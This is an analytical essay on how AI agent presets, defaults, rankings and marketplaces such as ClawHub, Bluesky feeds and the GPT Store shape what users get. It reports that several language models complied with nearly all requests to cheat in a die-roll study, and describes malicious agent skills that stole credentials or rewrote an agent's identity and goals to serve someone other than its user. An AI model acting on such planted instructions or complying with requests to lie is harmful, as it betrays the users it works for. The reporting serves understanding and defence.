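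Both vague methods were menus, one with three options and the other with seven. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. They said about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, while outside raters put the share at 40%. So people who wrote their own instructions asked for cheating about as often as people who stated explicit rules, or somewhat more often, but less often than people who used either menu. These results come from separate experiments, but the differences are large.

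Vagueness seems more likely than presets themselves to make people dishonest. A preset can be specific, and a user can write something vague, such as "get me as much money as you can". But writing at least makes people choose their own words, whereas a curator can give a dishonest preset a respectable name.

Suppose a menu includes a preset called "Best deal", which sometimes invents complaints to get refunds from airlines. Many users who pick it would never lie to an airline themselves or write instructions telling an agent to, so the preset fits them badly even if they are happy with the refunds.

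Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they didn't know what the machine would do. A menu would therefore need to describe what each preset does in awkward cases, such as "asks for refunds only when you are entitled to them". These descriptions wouldn't stop everyone from choosing a dishonest agent. In another experiment, people who saw agents' past reports of die rolls before choosing one preferred dishonest agents. They were also more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

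When people's written instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents refused about half of such requests, even though they earned more by complying. The language models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The stakes were also tiny, since nobody could gain more than 25 cents by lying.

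### Valuing what you made yourself

The participants in Brussels who had configured their delegate were more willing to delegate again. Research on consumer products offers a possible explanation unrelated to how well the delegate played.

In *Value creation by toolkits for user innovation and design*, Franke and Piller (2004) ran four experiments with 717 people, 267 of whom designed their own watch with a simple toolkit. *The value increment of mass-customized products* found that people were willing to pay more than twice as much for a watch they had designed, with similar premiums for phone covers, T-shirts and scarves.

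How strongly that supports configuring depends on what people were comparing their designs with. *Warum "Toolkits for User Innovation and Design" für ihre Nutzer Wert schaffen* explains that research on these toolkits measures the premium against the most popular standard product of the same quality, which amounts to a menu with one preset. Someone who could choose from 20 ready-made watches might find one they liked almost as much as their own design.

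Part of the premium also comes from pride. Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010), in *The "I Designed It Myself" Effect in Mass Customization*, describe amateur painters who would never sell their own pictures but would pay very little for a similar one by somebody else. In five studies, they found the same effect when people designed a product by clicking through options on a website. People would pay significantly more for a product they had designed, even after the researchers accounted for how well it matched their tastes and how much effort it took.

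The extra value came from a feeling of accomplishment, and it was larger when people liked the result and when they felt they had contributed more to the design. If the same effect occurs with agents, people who write their own instructions will tend to overrate the resulting agent. The effect would probably be stronger with a blank text box than with a few sliders, because the user contributes more.

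This hardly matters for a watch, because the enjoyment of wearing something they designed is part of what the owner paid for. But an agent's job is to make decisions, and a user's pride in their instructions doesn't improve a badly chosen flight. A company that compared presets with written instructions only by asking users how satisfied they were could therefore mistake that pride for a better fit.

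### Judging your own choice without knowing it is yours

Researchers can remove the effect of pride by hiding which option people made themselves. Benartzi and Thaler (2002) did this in *How Much Is Investor Autonomy Worth?* with employees who had chosen the investments in their own retirement plans. The employees brought in a recent statement, and the researchers estimated the range of retirement incomes that each portfolio might produce. They showed each person the estimates for three portfolios, labelled only A, B and C. One was the person's own, and the other two matched the average and median choices of their colleagues.

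Most people preferred the median portfolio to their own. In a summary of the study, Logue (2003) suggests that they may not have known enough about investments, or about their own preferences, to choose well.

The median portfolio is much like a preset based on what similar people have chosen. Most of these savers would apparently have been happier with it, and they would have avoided the trouble of choosing. They also made their original choices with real money, for a goal that mattered to them.

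Still, the estimates covered only retirement income and depended on assumptions about how investments would perform. Someone may have chosen cautious investments because their job was insecure, or avoided certain companies on principle, and the estimates would not reflect either reason. People also often like a middle option because it avoids extremes, so savers may have preferred the median portfolio for a reason that had little to do with their needs.

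The same kind of test would work for AI agents and would be easier to run. A company could give ten of a user's past trips to two agents, one following the user's own instructions and one using a popular preset such as Balanced, then show the user both sets of bookings without saying which was which. Someone who had written "buy the cheapest" might find they preferred the flights booked by the agent using the preset.

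## Defaults and the people who never choose

The savers in Benartzi and Thaler's study had at least picked their own investments. Many people never pick anything, so their AI agent follows the default. This can happen with either method. Someone who leaves the custom instructions box empty gets whatever behaviour the company chose for people who write nothing, and someone who writes about price but forgets emissions still gets the company's view of emissions.

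### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, describe three reasons, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that it takes no work. Many people check only whether the default is acceptable, without looking at the alternatives.

Endorsement means people take the default as a recommendation. Someone new to AI agents may reasonably assume that the company knows which preset suits most people. But Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found in 2017 that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them.

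Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have, so any change involves giving something up. Suppose the user from the flight example starts with Cheapest, which books flight A, and considers switching to Balanced, which books flight D. By the user's weights, D is better on time and emissions by a total of 0.28 and worse on price by 0.20, so switching would gain 0.08. But people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. If the loss on price feels twice as large as it is, it counts as 0.40 and the user stays with Cheapest. If the same user had started with Balanced, they would have kept Balanced.

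### Pensions and other evidence

The best-known evidence comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension account. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out. Participation rose sharply. Many of the new participants also kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few employees had picked when they had to sign up themselves. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

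*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) summarizes this study and later ones. Automatic enrolment can raise participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points, and about three quarters of participants keep both defaults at first. So a default's popularity is weak evidence of how well it fits users. If three quarters of users kept the Balanced preset because it was the default, most of them might have kept Fastest if that had been the default instead.

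Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and decisions ranging from organ donation to shopping. Each dataset compared an option that people had to select with the same option already selected. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

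The results varied widely. Defaults had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 cases, no significant effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. They had more effect on consumer choices and probably less on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold environmental preferences more strongly. If so, a user who cares a lot about emissions is more likely than most to change an agent's default.

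Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered each of the three reasons, to find out which mattered most. Defaults had more effect when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Ease made no measurable difference, but that may be misleading because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch. In real life, the difficulty of switching can vary enormously. Chileans could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but the government later required a notarised statement.

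### What survives correction for publication bias

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measured effects of nudges and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Others soon objected that this average was inflated because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many results are missing.

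| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

For nudges that provide information, the corrected data strongly favour no average effect. For the group that includes defaults, the corrected average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence is almost evenly balanced between some effect and none. When the analysis includes only the most precise result from each study, the evidence favours an effect by about three to one.

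Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception for defaults, but they cited the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as their evidence, so this isn't independent support.

Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that the corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, that assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. It's also possible that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction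 have an average effect of 0.26. The research-methods blog Data Colada rejects both the original and corrected averages because they pool studies of quite different things.

None of these corrections gives a figure for defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check suggested that the missing studies had larger effects than the published ones and that the true average might be 0.80, but they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The pension findings are harder to dismiss, because they come from what employees did with their own pay and have recurred in later studies. It seems safe to say that defaults can have very large effects, but not that a typical default moves people by 0.68 standard deviations.

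Defaults seem to matter less when people stop to think. In a series of experiments, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. *Framing the Default* (2024) reports weak or no effects when people considered a hypothetical change of job or a course of medication. Participants in such experiments have the decision in front of them, whereas a new employee can ignore a pension form for years. A person who opens ChatGPT for a recipe is probably more like the employee.

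### What happened when ChatGPT chose the model

The clearest evidence on defaults in AI products is about how capable a model people use, more than whose values it follows. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had to select one from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) remarked on how few people, judging by these figures, had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

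Altman gave the figures within days of the launch, so curiosity about a new model may explain part of the rise. Some people had no questions that needed a reasoning model. But daily use more than tripled among Plus subscribers, who were paying for access to better models but had mostly not been selecting them.

The launch also showed that people can become attached to a default. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, and many users protested. The router was sending some questions to the wrong model, too. Within about a week, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, VentureBeat reported. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

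The protest looks like an example of the endowment effect, since people were losing something they were used to. But their preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who has talked to a model every day for a year knows it far better than someone who picks a personality from a one-line description. However, the protesters were self-selected, so their complaints don't show what most users wanted.

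In December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free and Go users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected a reasoning model. The Decoder, drawing on a report in WIRED, gives three reasons. OpenAI said user feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder itself pointed to the cost of running those models.

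All three could be true, and they have different implications for fit. If people left because they disliked waiting, the router may have served them badly even when it produced better answers. But a user who gives up after a minute never sees the better answer, so their leaving doesn't show that the answer wasn't worth the wait. If cost was the main reason, the change isn't evidence of what users wanted.

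A default can also change while its users do nothing. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time because it had observed that people preferred faster responses, and later that month it made the default personality more conversational. The first change also accidentally shortened the Extended setting, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February.

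In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free and Go users and gave them a Think button for harder questions, while Plus and Pro subscribers got a thinking slider. So free users again have to ask for extra reasoning, though a button beside the question is easier to notice than a list of model names.

It would be more useful to know how many people change their personality preset or write custom instructions, since those settings come closer to a user's values. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either figure. The old model menu suggests the numbers could be low, but people may care more about an agent's tone than about which model it uses.

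### How much the default matters

Suppose a share q of users keep the default. Then

average value = q × (value of the default) + (1 − q) × (average value for those who choose)

Suppose also that everyone has the weights from the flight example, so Balanced is worth 0.67 to each person and Fastest is worth 0.53. Suppose 90% keep the default and the rest pick Balanced. If the default is Fastest, the average value is 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.544. If the default is Balanced, the average value is 0.67.

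A curator could instead keep Fastest as the default and add a perfect preset that books flight B, worth 0.685. If everyone who chooses a preset picks this one, the average rises from 0.544 to 0.5455. Changing the default to Balanced raises the average 84 times as much. Even if only half of users keep the default, changing it raises the average about nine times as much as adding the perfect preset.

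A bigger text box or better advice on writing prompts likewise helps only the people who write instructions. For everyone else, the company's default is the only guidance the agent gets.

### When to make people choose

A company can also have no default and require everyone to choose. Carroll and colleagues studied a large American firm that did this by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). Only 5% failed to return it, probably because it came in a packet with other forms that the law required. The firm then moved to a telephone system, and employees who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

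Carroll and colleagues compared people who joined the firm in the first seven months of 1997, who had to choose, with those who joined in the same months of 1998, who did not. The required choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after joining, employees who had to choose were saving about as much as the others were after 30 months. Other changes made the plan more attractive in 1998, so the true effect may be larger. However, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of replacing paper with a telephone call.

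They then used a mathematical model to work out which system is best. A default works well when most people would be best off with the same option. Requiring a choice works better when people's best options differ widely and people tend to procrastinate. The case for a default is stronger when whoever sets it knows more about what suits people than they do themselves.

The flight presets show why differences between users matter. Suppose a simplified menu contains only Balanced and Fastest. Half of users have the weights from the flight example, and the other half care mostly about speed, with the same weights as the Fastest preset.

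| What happens | Value to the first group | Value to the speed-minded group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps Balanced | 0.67 | 0.635 | 0.653 |
| Everyone keeps Fastest | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.700 |
| Everyone picks the better preset | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.770 |
| Everyone picks at random | 0.60 | 0.753 | 0.676 |

Requiring a choice beats the best default only if more than about 63% of people pick the better preset. If the time and trouble of choosing is equivalent to losing 0.02 per person, the required share rises to about 73%. Ellis and Huang's subjects reached 56% when they chose how to guide an agent, although that comparison was harder than the one between Balanced and Fastest. If all users belonged to the first group, a required choice could never beat Balanced as the default, however carefully people chose.

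The effort of choosing also matters less for an agent that someone will use often. A few minutes of choosing can improve hundreds of later bookings, but for a single trip the default may be good enough.

Because people procrastinate, a mediocre default can do more harm than a bad one. Suppose changing a preset takes ten minutes, but feels like only eight if it can wait until tomorrow. If the default wastes one minute a day, waiting feels like losing 1 + 8 = 9 minutes, which is less than ten, so the user puts off the change every day and loses six hours in a year. If the default wastes three minutes a day, waiting feels like losing 3 + 8 = 11 minutes, so the user changes the preset at once and loses only ten minutes. For this reason, Choi, Laibson and colleagues conclude in *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults* that it is sometimes best to set a default that suits hardly anyone. This would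 be risky with an AI agent, because users can only react to a bad default if they notice it, and people often fail to notice when an agent has served them poorly.

The main objection to requiring a choice is that people may choose carelessly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement makes people struggle with a decision they may not be qualified to make, at a time that may not suit them. The choices in their study don't look careless, since employees quickly settled on savings rates similar to those that others reached much later. But those employees had up to 30 days to make a decision about their own pay. Someone who has to pick a preset before an agent will book a flight is likely to pick whichever is quickest. The company would then have a record of an active choice that reflects the user's values no better than a default does.

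The timing of the question may matter as much as whether people have to answer it. If an agent asks only when a booking depends on the answer, the user can choose between two flights with known prices and times, which is easier than choosing between labels like Cheapest and Balanced. But each question interrupts the user, so an agent that asked about every trade-off would be much less useful.

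## How agent marketplaces rank and recommend

A user can read all seven of ChatGPT's personality descriptions in a minute. ClawHub, a public registry where people share add-ons for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, had 65,175 listings in June 2026, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). A user sees only a tiny part of a list that long, and which part depends on how the listings are ranked.

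A preset's author submits a listing with a name and a description. The marketplace screens it, perhaps with a malware scanner, and adds it to the catalogue. When someone searches or opens the front page, a program ranks the listings, and the page displays the first few, often with download counts or stars. The user picks one, which adds to the counts that determine the ranking for the next visitor. A marketplace may rank its own products higher, but a ranking can also mislead people unintentionally.

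### How a worse preset can win

Researchers who study web search often use a simple model of ranked lists, called the examination model:

chance of selection = chance of being seen × appeal once seen

Appeal here means the share of people who would install a preset after looking at it. Suppose everyone who visits a marketplace has the weights from the flight example, so Balanced gives them a loss of 0.015 and Cheapest a loss of 0.095. Of those who look at Balanced, 30% install it, compared with 10% for Cheapest. About 80% of visitors see the preset in first place, but only 20% see the one in fifth.

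| Order | Installs of Cheapest per 1,000 visitors | Installs of Balanced per 1,000 visitors | Average loss per install |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first, Balanced fifth | 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 80 | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 60 | 0.061 |
| Balanced first, Cheapest fifth | 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 | 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 240 | 0.021 |

In the first row, Cheapest gets more installs than Balanced, even though Balanced suits these users better and appeals to three times as large a share of the people who see it.

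The percentages are invented, but a fourfold gap between first and fifth place is plausible. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe a feed they run on the social network Bluesky, which shows people posts about research papers from accounts they follow. Users were four times as likely to like the post at the top as one that never got above fifth place. The feed shows the newest posts first, so a post's position doesn't reflect its quality. Some users may prefer newer posts, though, and skimming a post takes far less effort than examining an agent.

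The examination model assumes that a preset's position affects only whether people see it. If people also take a high rank as a recommendation, as many do with defaults, ranking first also makes a preset more appealing.

### When popularity feeds on itself

Suppose the marketplace ranks presets by total installs. Whichever preset gets ahead early then stays ahead. If Cheapest starts in first place, every thousand visitors add 80 installs to its total and 60 to Balanced's. If Balanced starts in first place, it gains 240 installs for every 20 that Cheapest gains.

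Balanced can overtake Cheapest from fifth place only if the share of its viewers who install it is more than four times as high, because Cheapest has four times as many viewers. Even if 45% of its viewers installed it, Balanced would gain 90 installs per 1,000 marketplace visitors, compared with 80 for Cheapest. If it started 1,000 installs behind, it would need 100,000 visitors to catch up.

A marketplace can correct for position by ranking presets on installs per view. If Cheapest gets 80 installs from 800 views (10%) and Balanced gets 60 from 200 (30%), Balanced moves to the top. The marketplace has to record what each visitor saw, and it has to show new listings to some visitors before it can rank them. Installs per view also measures only how much a preset appeals to people, which can differ from how well it suits them. If people give price too much weight when they choose, Cheapest's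 install rate will overstate how well it suits them.

In the best-known experiment on visible popularity, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero.

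When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less popular. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, even though each world had the same songs and the same kind of visitors. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page.

The songs people liked best without seeing the counts still rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th among people who couldn't see the counts, but first in one world and 40th in another.

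In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity figures partway through the experiment, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

Agents could be more prone to this than songs, because a visitor to Music Lab could judge a song in a few minutes, while someone who can't tell how an agent will behave has more reason to follow other people's choices. Popularity is also a poor guide for anyone with unusual values. Even if a ranking exactly matched what most people wanted, a user who cared mainly about speed might have to scroll a long way to find Fastest.

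### Bluesky's market for feeds

Bluesky has the best-measured open market for algorithms that reflect different values, though the algorithms are social media feeds rather than agents. A feed is a program that selects and orders posts. Anyone can create one, and users can switch between as many as they like. Bluesky's developers wanted "an open and diverse marketplace of algorithms" (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024, *Bluesky and the AT Protocol*). Like a preset, a feed reflects its creator's judgement about what matters. One art feed, for example, favours artists with few followers and bans AI-generated images.

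People created feeds much more eagerly than they adopted them. According to Quelle and Bovet's *Bluesky* (2025), 18,352 people had made 39,639 feeds by May 2024, but fewer than 3% of the network's five million users had liked even one. Quelle and Bovet report an average of about two likes per feed, but their totals imply about 7.5. They appear to have swapped this figure with the average number of feeds liked by users who had liked at least one, which was 2.1. The ten most popular feeds had a sixth of all likes. People can use a feed without liking it, so likes understate use, but bookmarks are private and there is no better public measure.

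The market has since grown, but likes are not spread much more evenly. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators in January 2026. The average had risen to about 15 likes per feed, but 44% of feeds had none. Feeds with at least one like had a median of three and a maximum of 50,757. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

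This pattern doesn't prove that the ranking was at fault, because many feeds were probably never meant for a wide audience and others didn't work. In spring 2024, 9.4% of feeds had never shown a post and 21.8% had shown none in the past month, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024).

Three services hosted 95.8% of the feeds, and one of them, Skyfeed, hosted 86%. Feeds that adapted to each user made up only 0.09% of the total but were among the most popular. Most of these had to run on their creators' own systems.

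Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 24 feed creators and two people who had built tools for them. Some creators managed their feeds like communities, welcoming newcomers and removing spam. Others described their approach as "set it and forget it". Some didn't fully understand the filters they had written and avoided changing them. All said users rarely gave feedback. Most were unpaid. The creator of one of the largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 a year from advertising and gave about half away. A user who picks a feed, or an agent preset made by a hobbyist, therefore can't assume that anyone is still checking whether it works.

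Several creators also blamed Bluesky for making feeds hard to find. One complained that new users see "the same top feeds from two years ago", as one would expect if early popularity leads to more popularity. Another had sent thousands of messages to potential users. Greenwood and Garg also gained nearly all their users by word of mouth. About half stopped using the feed after the first week, but the rest were using it almost as often 16 weeks later. People seem able to tell fairly quickly whether a feed suits them, which is probably harder with an agent they use only for an occasional trip.

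As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You, a feed that adapts to each user, became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky, even though users could choose from tens of thousands of ready-made feeds.

### From the GPT Store to agent skills

OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, was the first very large public menu of AI presets. It offered custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and tools. OpenAI said people had made more than three million custom GPTs, although many were private.

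The store gave users little information for choosing a GPT. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined the store that March and found that many descriptions were too short and general to explain what a GPT did. A few exaggerated the GPT's abilities or didn't match its function. The store showed no user ratings or reviews at the time. It had a category named after DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, but none for travel, finance or health.

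*GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) found that a substantial share of people who promoted their GPTs on an outside site wanted to attract visitors to their blogs or paid services. A GPT can serve that purpose without suiting its users well.

OpenAI has since stopped people from creating GPTs on personal accounts. It plans to replace existing GPTs with plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. For most affected Enterprise customers, GPTs will be retired on 11 December 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT also has a directory of apps, which OpenAI reviews before listing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches app submissions and rolls out store in the new year*.

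GPTs don't use a person's custom instructions or saved memory. Someone who picks one of these presets instead of writing new instructions therefore also loses the benefit of any priorities they have already described in ChatGPT's settings while they use it.

Much of the recent growth has been in skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a skill as a folder of written instructions for doing a particular task, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. A skill is usually narrower than a full preset, but it can affect an agent's decisions in the same way.

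The number of skills on ClawHub nearly doubled in three months in spring 2026. By June, the median skill had 515 downloads. The most popular 1% of skills had 21% of all downloads, the top 10% had 47%, and the bottom half had 19%. Downloads were less concentrated than one might expect for such a long list.

Users had very little else to judge by. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments. ClawHub later stopped showing the text of comments. Users can't tell from a download count whether the people who downloaded a skill used it, liked it or removed it the next day.

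### Malicious listings

Download counts can also be fake. In early 2026, security researchers traced a campaign of at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), one account published 677 of them. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated the download counts and ratings so that the fakes appeared above the genuine skills. In the examination model, the fake downloads made users more likely to see the skills, and the familiar names made the skills more appealing. The attack also took little effort, because publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

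The share of malicious skills seems to be small. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a scan of about 150,000 skills. The scanner flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious, about 0.3% of those scanned. That is a minimum, since the scanner probably missed some. All seven registries scanned contained some of the 400, including three that said they ran security checks. Even a small share of listings could reach many users if attackers push them to the top of the rankings.

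Most of these attacks have little to do with an agent's values. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% told the user or the agent to install a fake software prerequisite. But at least two skills rewrote the agent's identity and goals. An agent with a skill like that could keep working normally in most respects while serving someone other than its user.

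Automated screening misses many skills that need a closer look. ClawHub displays results from three scanners, which disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. To see which was right, Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed a closer look, though that doesn't mean they were malicious. These figures apply to a pool of 276 skills that the researchers could reconstruct exactly, not to all of ClawHub.

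### What a listing shows about an agent's values

Even perfect security screening wouldn't show whether an agent shares its user's priorities. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compares how three marketplaces evaluate skills. ClawHub looks for malware and checks things like a skill's purpose, the scope of its instructions and its use of credentials. SkillHub rates security, practicality, output quality, clarity of instructions, maintainability and innovation. SkillsMP doesn't evaluate skills. A travel skill could score well on all of these measures and still give no weight to emissions, even if its user cares about them.

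An agent's instructions are more informative, if users can read them. Skills are mostly plain text, so anyone can open the file and check it. For a GPT, OpenAI suggests reviewing the description and sample questions. SpaceXAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has been testing a marketplace for Grok bots that shows a bot's instructions before the user installs it.

Reading the instructions would expose a line such as "always prefer our partner airline", but it would help less with "find the best value", which could lead an agent to book flight A, B or D. The same text can also produce different behaviour in different models, as Ellis and Huang found with Claude and GPT-5.4. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves GPTs to a similar one, so a GPT may change without its author editing it. Authors can also revise their work, and about 41% of the skills on ClawHub have more than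 one version.

Users could learn more about an agent's values if its listing showed some of its decisions. For example, a marketplace could give every travel agent the four flights described earlier and show which one it books. Users could then see whether they would have made the same choice, without knowing anything about weights. Each decision also narrows down what the agent's weights could be, just as a user's past bookings narrow down what the user's weights could be.

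A dozen such cases might help a user more than any description. But authors would have a reason to tune their agents to the published cases, so the marketplace would have to keep changing them. The cases would also need to go beyond ordinary bookings, because agents with different values may handle those identically. None of the evaluations in *Inside the Skill Market* works this way.

### When software does the choosing

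A user can also have an agent search the marketplace. In November 2026, Amazon added this option to AWS Marketplace, where companies buy business software. The buyer describes what it wants to build, and an agent lists the requirements and looks for products that meet them. Shao (2026) reports in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that a company can give the agent a budget and decide which purchases need a person's approval.

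An agent can examine far more options than a person would. Adam Markowitz, who runs the compliance company Drata, told Shao that a single security review can involve 50 to 60 requirements and weeks of correspondence. An agent can check a vendor's documents against those requirements in minutes and quote the passage behind each conclusion so a person can verify it.

In principle, this should make position less important, since an agent doesn't get tired before it reaches the hundredth listing. But agents have other weaknesses. For example, Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that they are susceptible to discount labels and best-seller badges. Sellers could design listings to exploit this, much as the attackers on ClawHub exploited download counts.

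Security requirements are also easier to check than values, because companies have already written them down. To pick a travel preset for someone, an agent would have to know how much that person cares about emissions. The user would then have to explain their priorities to the agent, even if they wanted a preset to avoid doing so.

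## The power of whoever composes the menu

A user, or an agent searching on the user's behalf, can pick only from what the curator lists. Besides leaving options out, a curator can add options that make others look better, name and order the presets, choose the default, and set limits that no preset may cross. Order and defaults are powerful because most people see only the top of a long list and many never change a setting. The curator's other methods are harder for users to notice.

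### Leaving out an option

Suppose the airline that operates flight A pays the curator a commission. The user from the flight example picks Balanced, which books flight D, worth 0.67 to the user. If the curator drops Balanced from the menu, the best remaining preset for the user is Cheapest, which books flight A, worth 0.59. The user loses 0.08, or about 12% of the value, and the curator earns the commission.

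The curator can leave Balanced off the menu without lying. Cheapest is accurately named, and a user who compares it with Fastest, worth 0.53, may be pleased. Someone who cares mainly about speed loses nothing. Only people who remember Balanced, or who have seen another company's menu, would know that an option was missing.

Renaming a preset can have much the same effect as removing it. If the curator keeps Balanced but calls it "Eco", a user who cares most about price will probably skip it. The name would still be accurate, since flight D is the cleanest of the four.

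### Take it or leave it

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal worked out how much someone can gain by controlling the options. They studied referendums on public spending, in which an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, the law sets a fallback, which might be last year's budget or no money at all. Nobody else can make a proposal, so voters can't hold out for the budget they would like best.

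The same reasoning applies to a user and a single preset. Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures an agent's autonomy, where 0 means it asks before every step and 1 means it never asks. The user's ideal is 0.4. If the user turns the preset down, they are left with a basic agent at 0.1, which is 0.3 too low. They will therefore accept any preset within 0.3 of their ideal, up to 0.7. A curator who would like 1.0 offers 0.7, and the user accepts. The user is then no better off than with the fallback, because 0.7 is as far from 0.4 as 0.1 is. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people accept when they are indifferent. A cautious curator could offer 0.69.)

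As long as the fallback is below the user's ideal, the most the curator can get is twice the ideal minus the fallback.

| Fallback | Distance from the user's ideal of 0.4 | Highest autonomy the user accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The worse the fallback is for the user, the more the curator can get. With a fallback of 0.35, the curator can get at most 0.45, which is close to what the user wanted.

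These figures apply to a user who is bothered as much by too much autonomy as by too little. If each step above the ideal instead bothers the user twice as much as a step below it, a user with a fallback of 0.1 accepts presets only up to 0.55. People who worry about what an agent might do unsupervised therefore have some protection, provided they can tell how much autonomy a preset gives the agent.

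In the 1970s, the US Congress considered bills that would make federal programmes justify their funding from zero every few years, to cut waste. Romer and Rosenthal point out that if Congress is unwilling to let a programme end, a fallback of zero lets the agency in charge ask for more, so a fallback above zero could control spending better.

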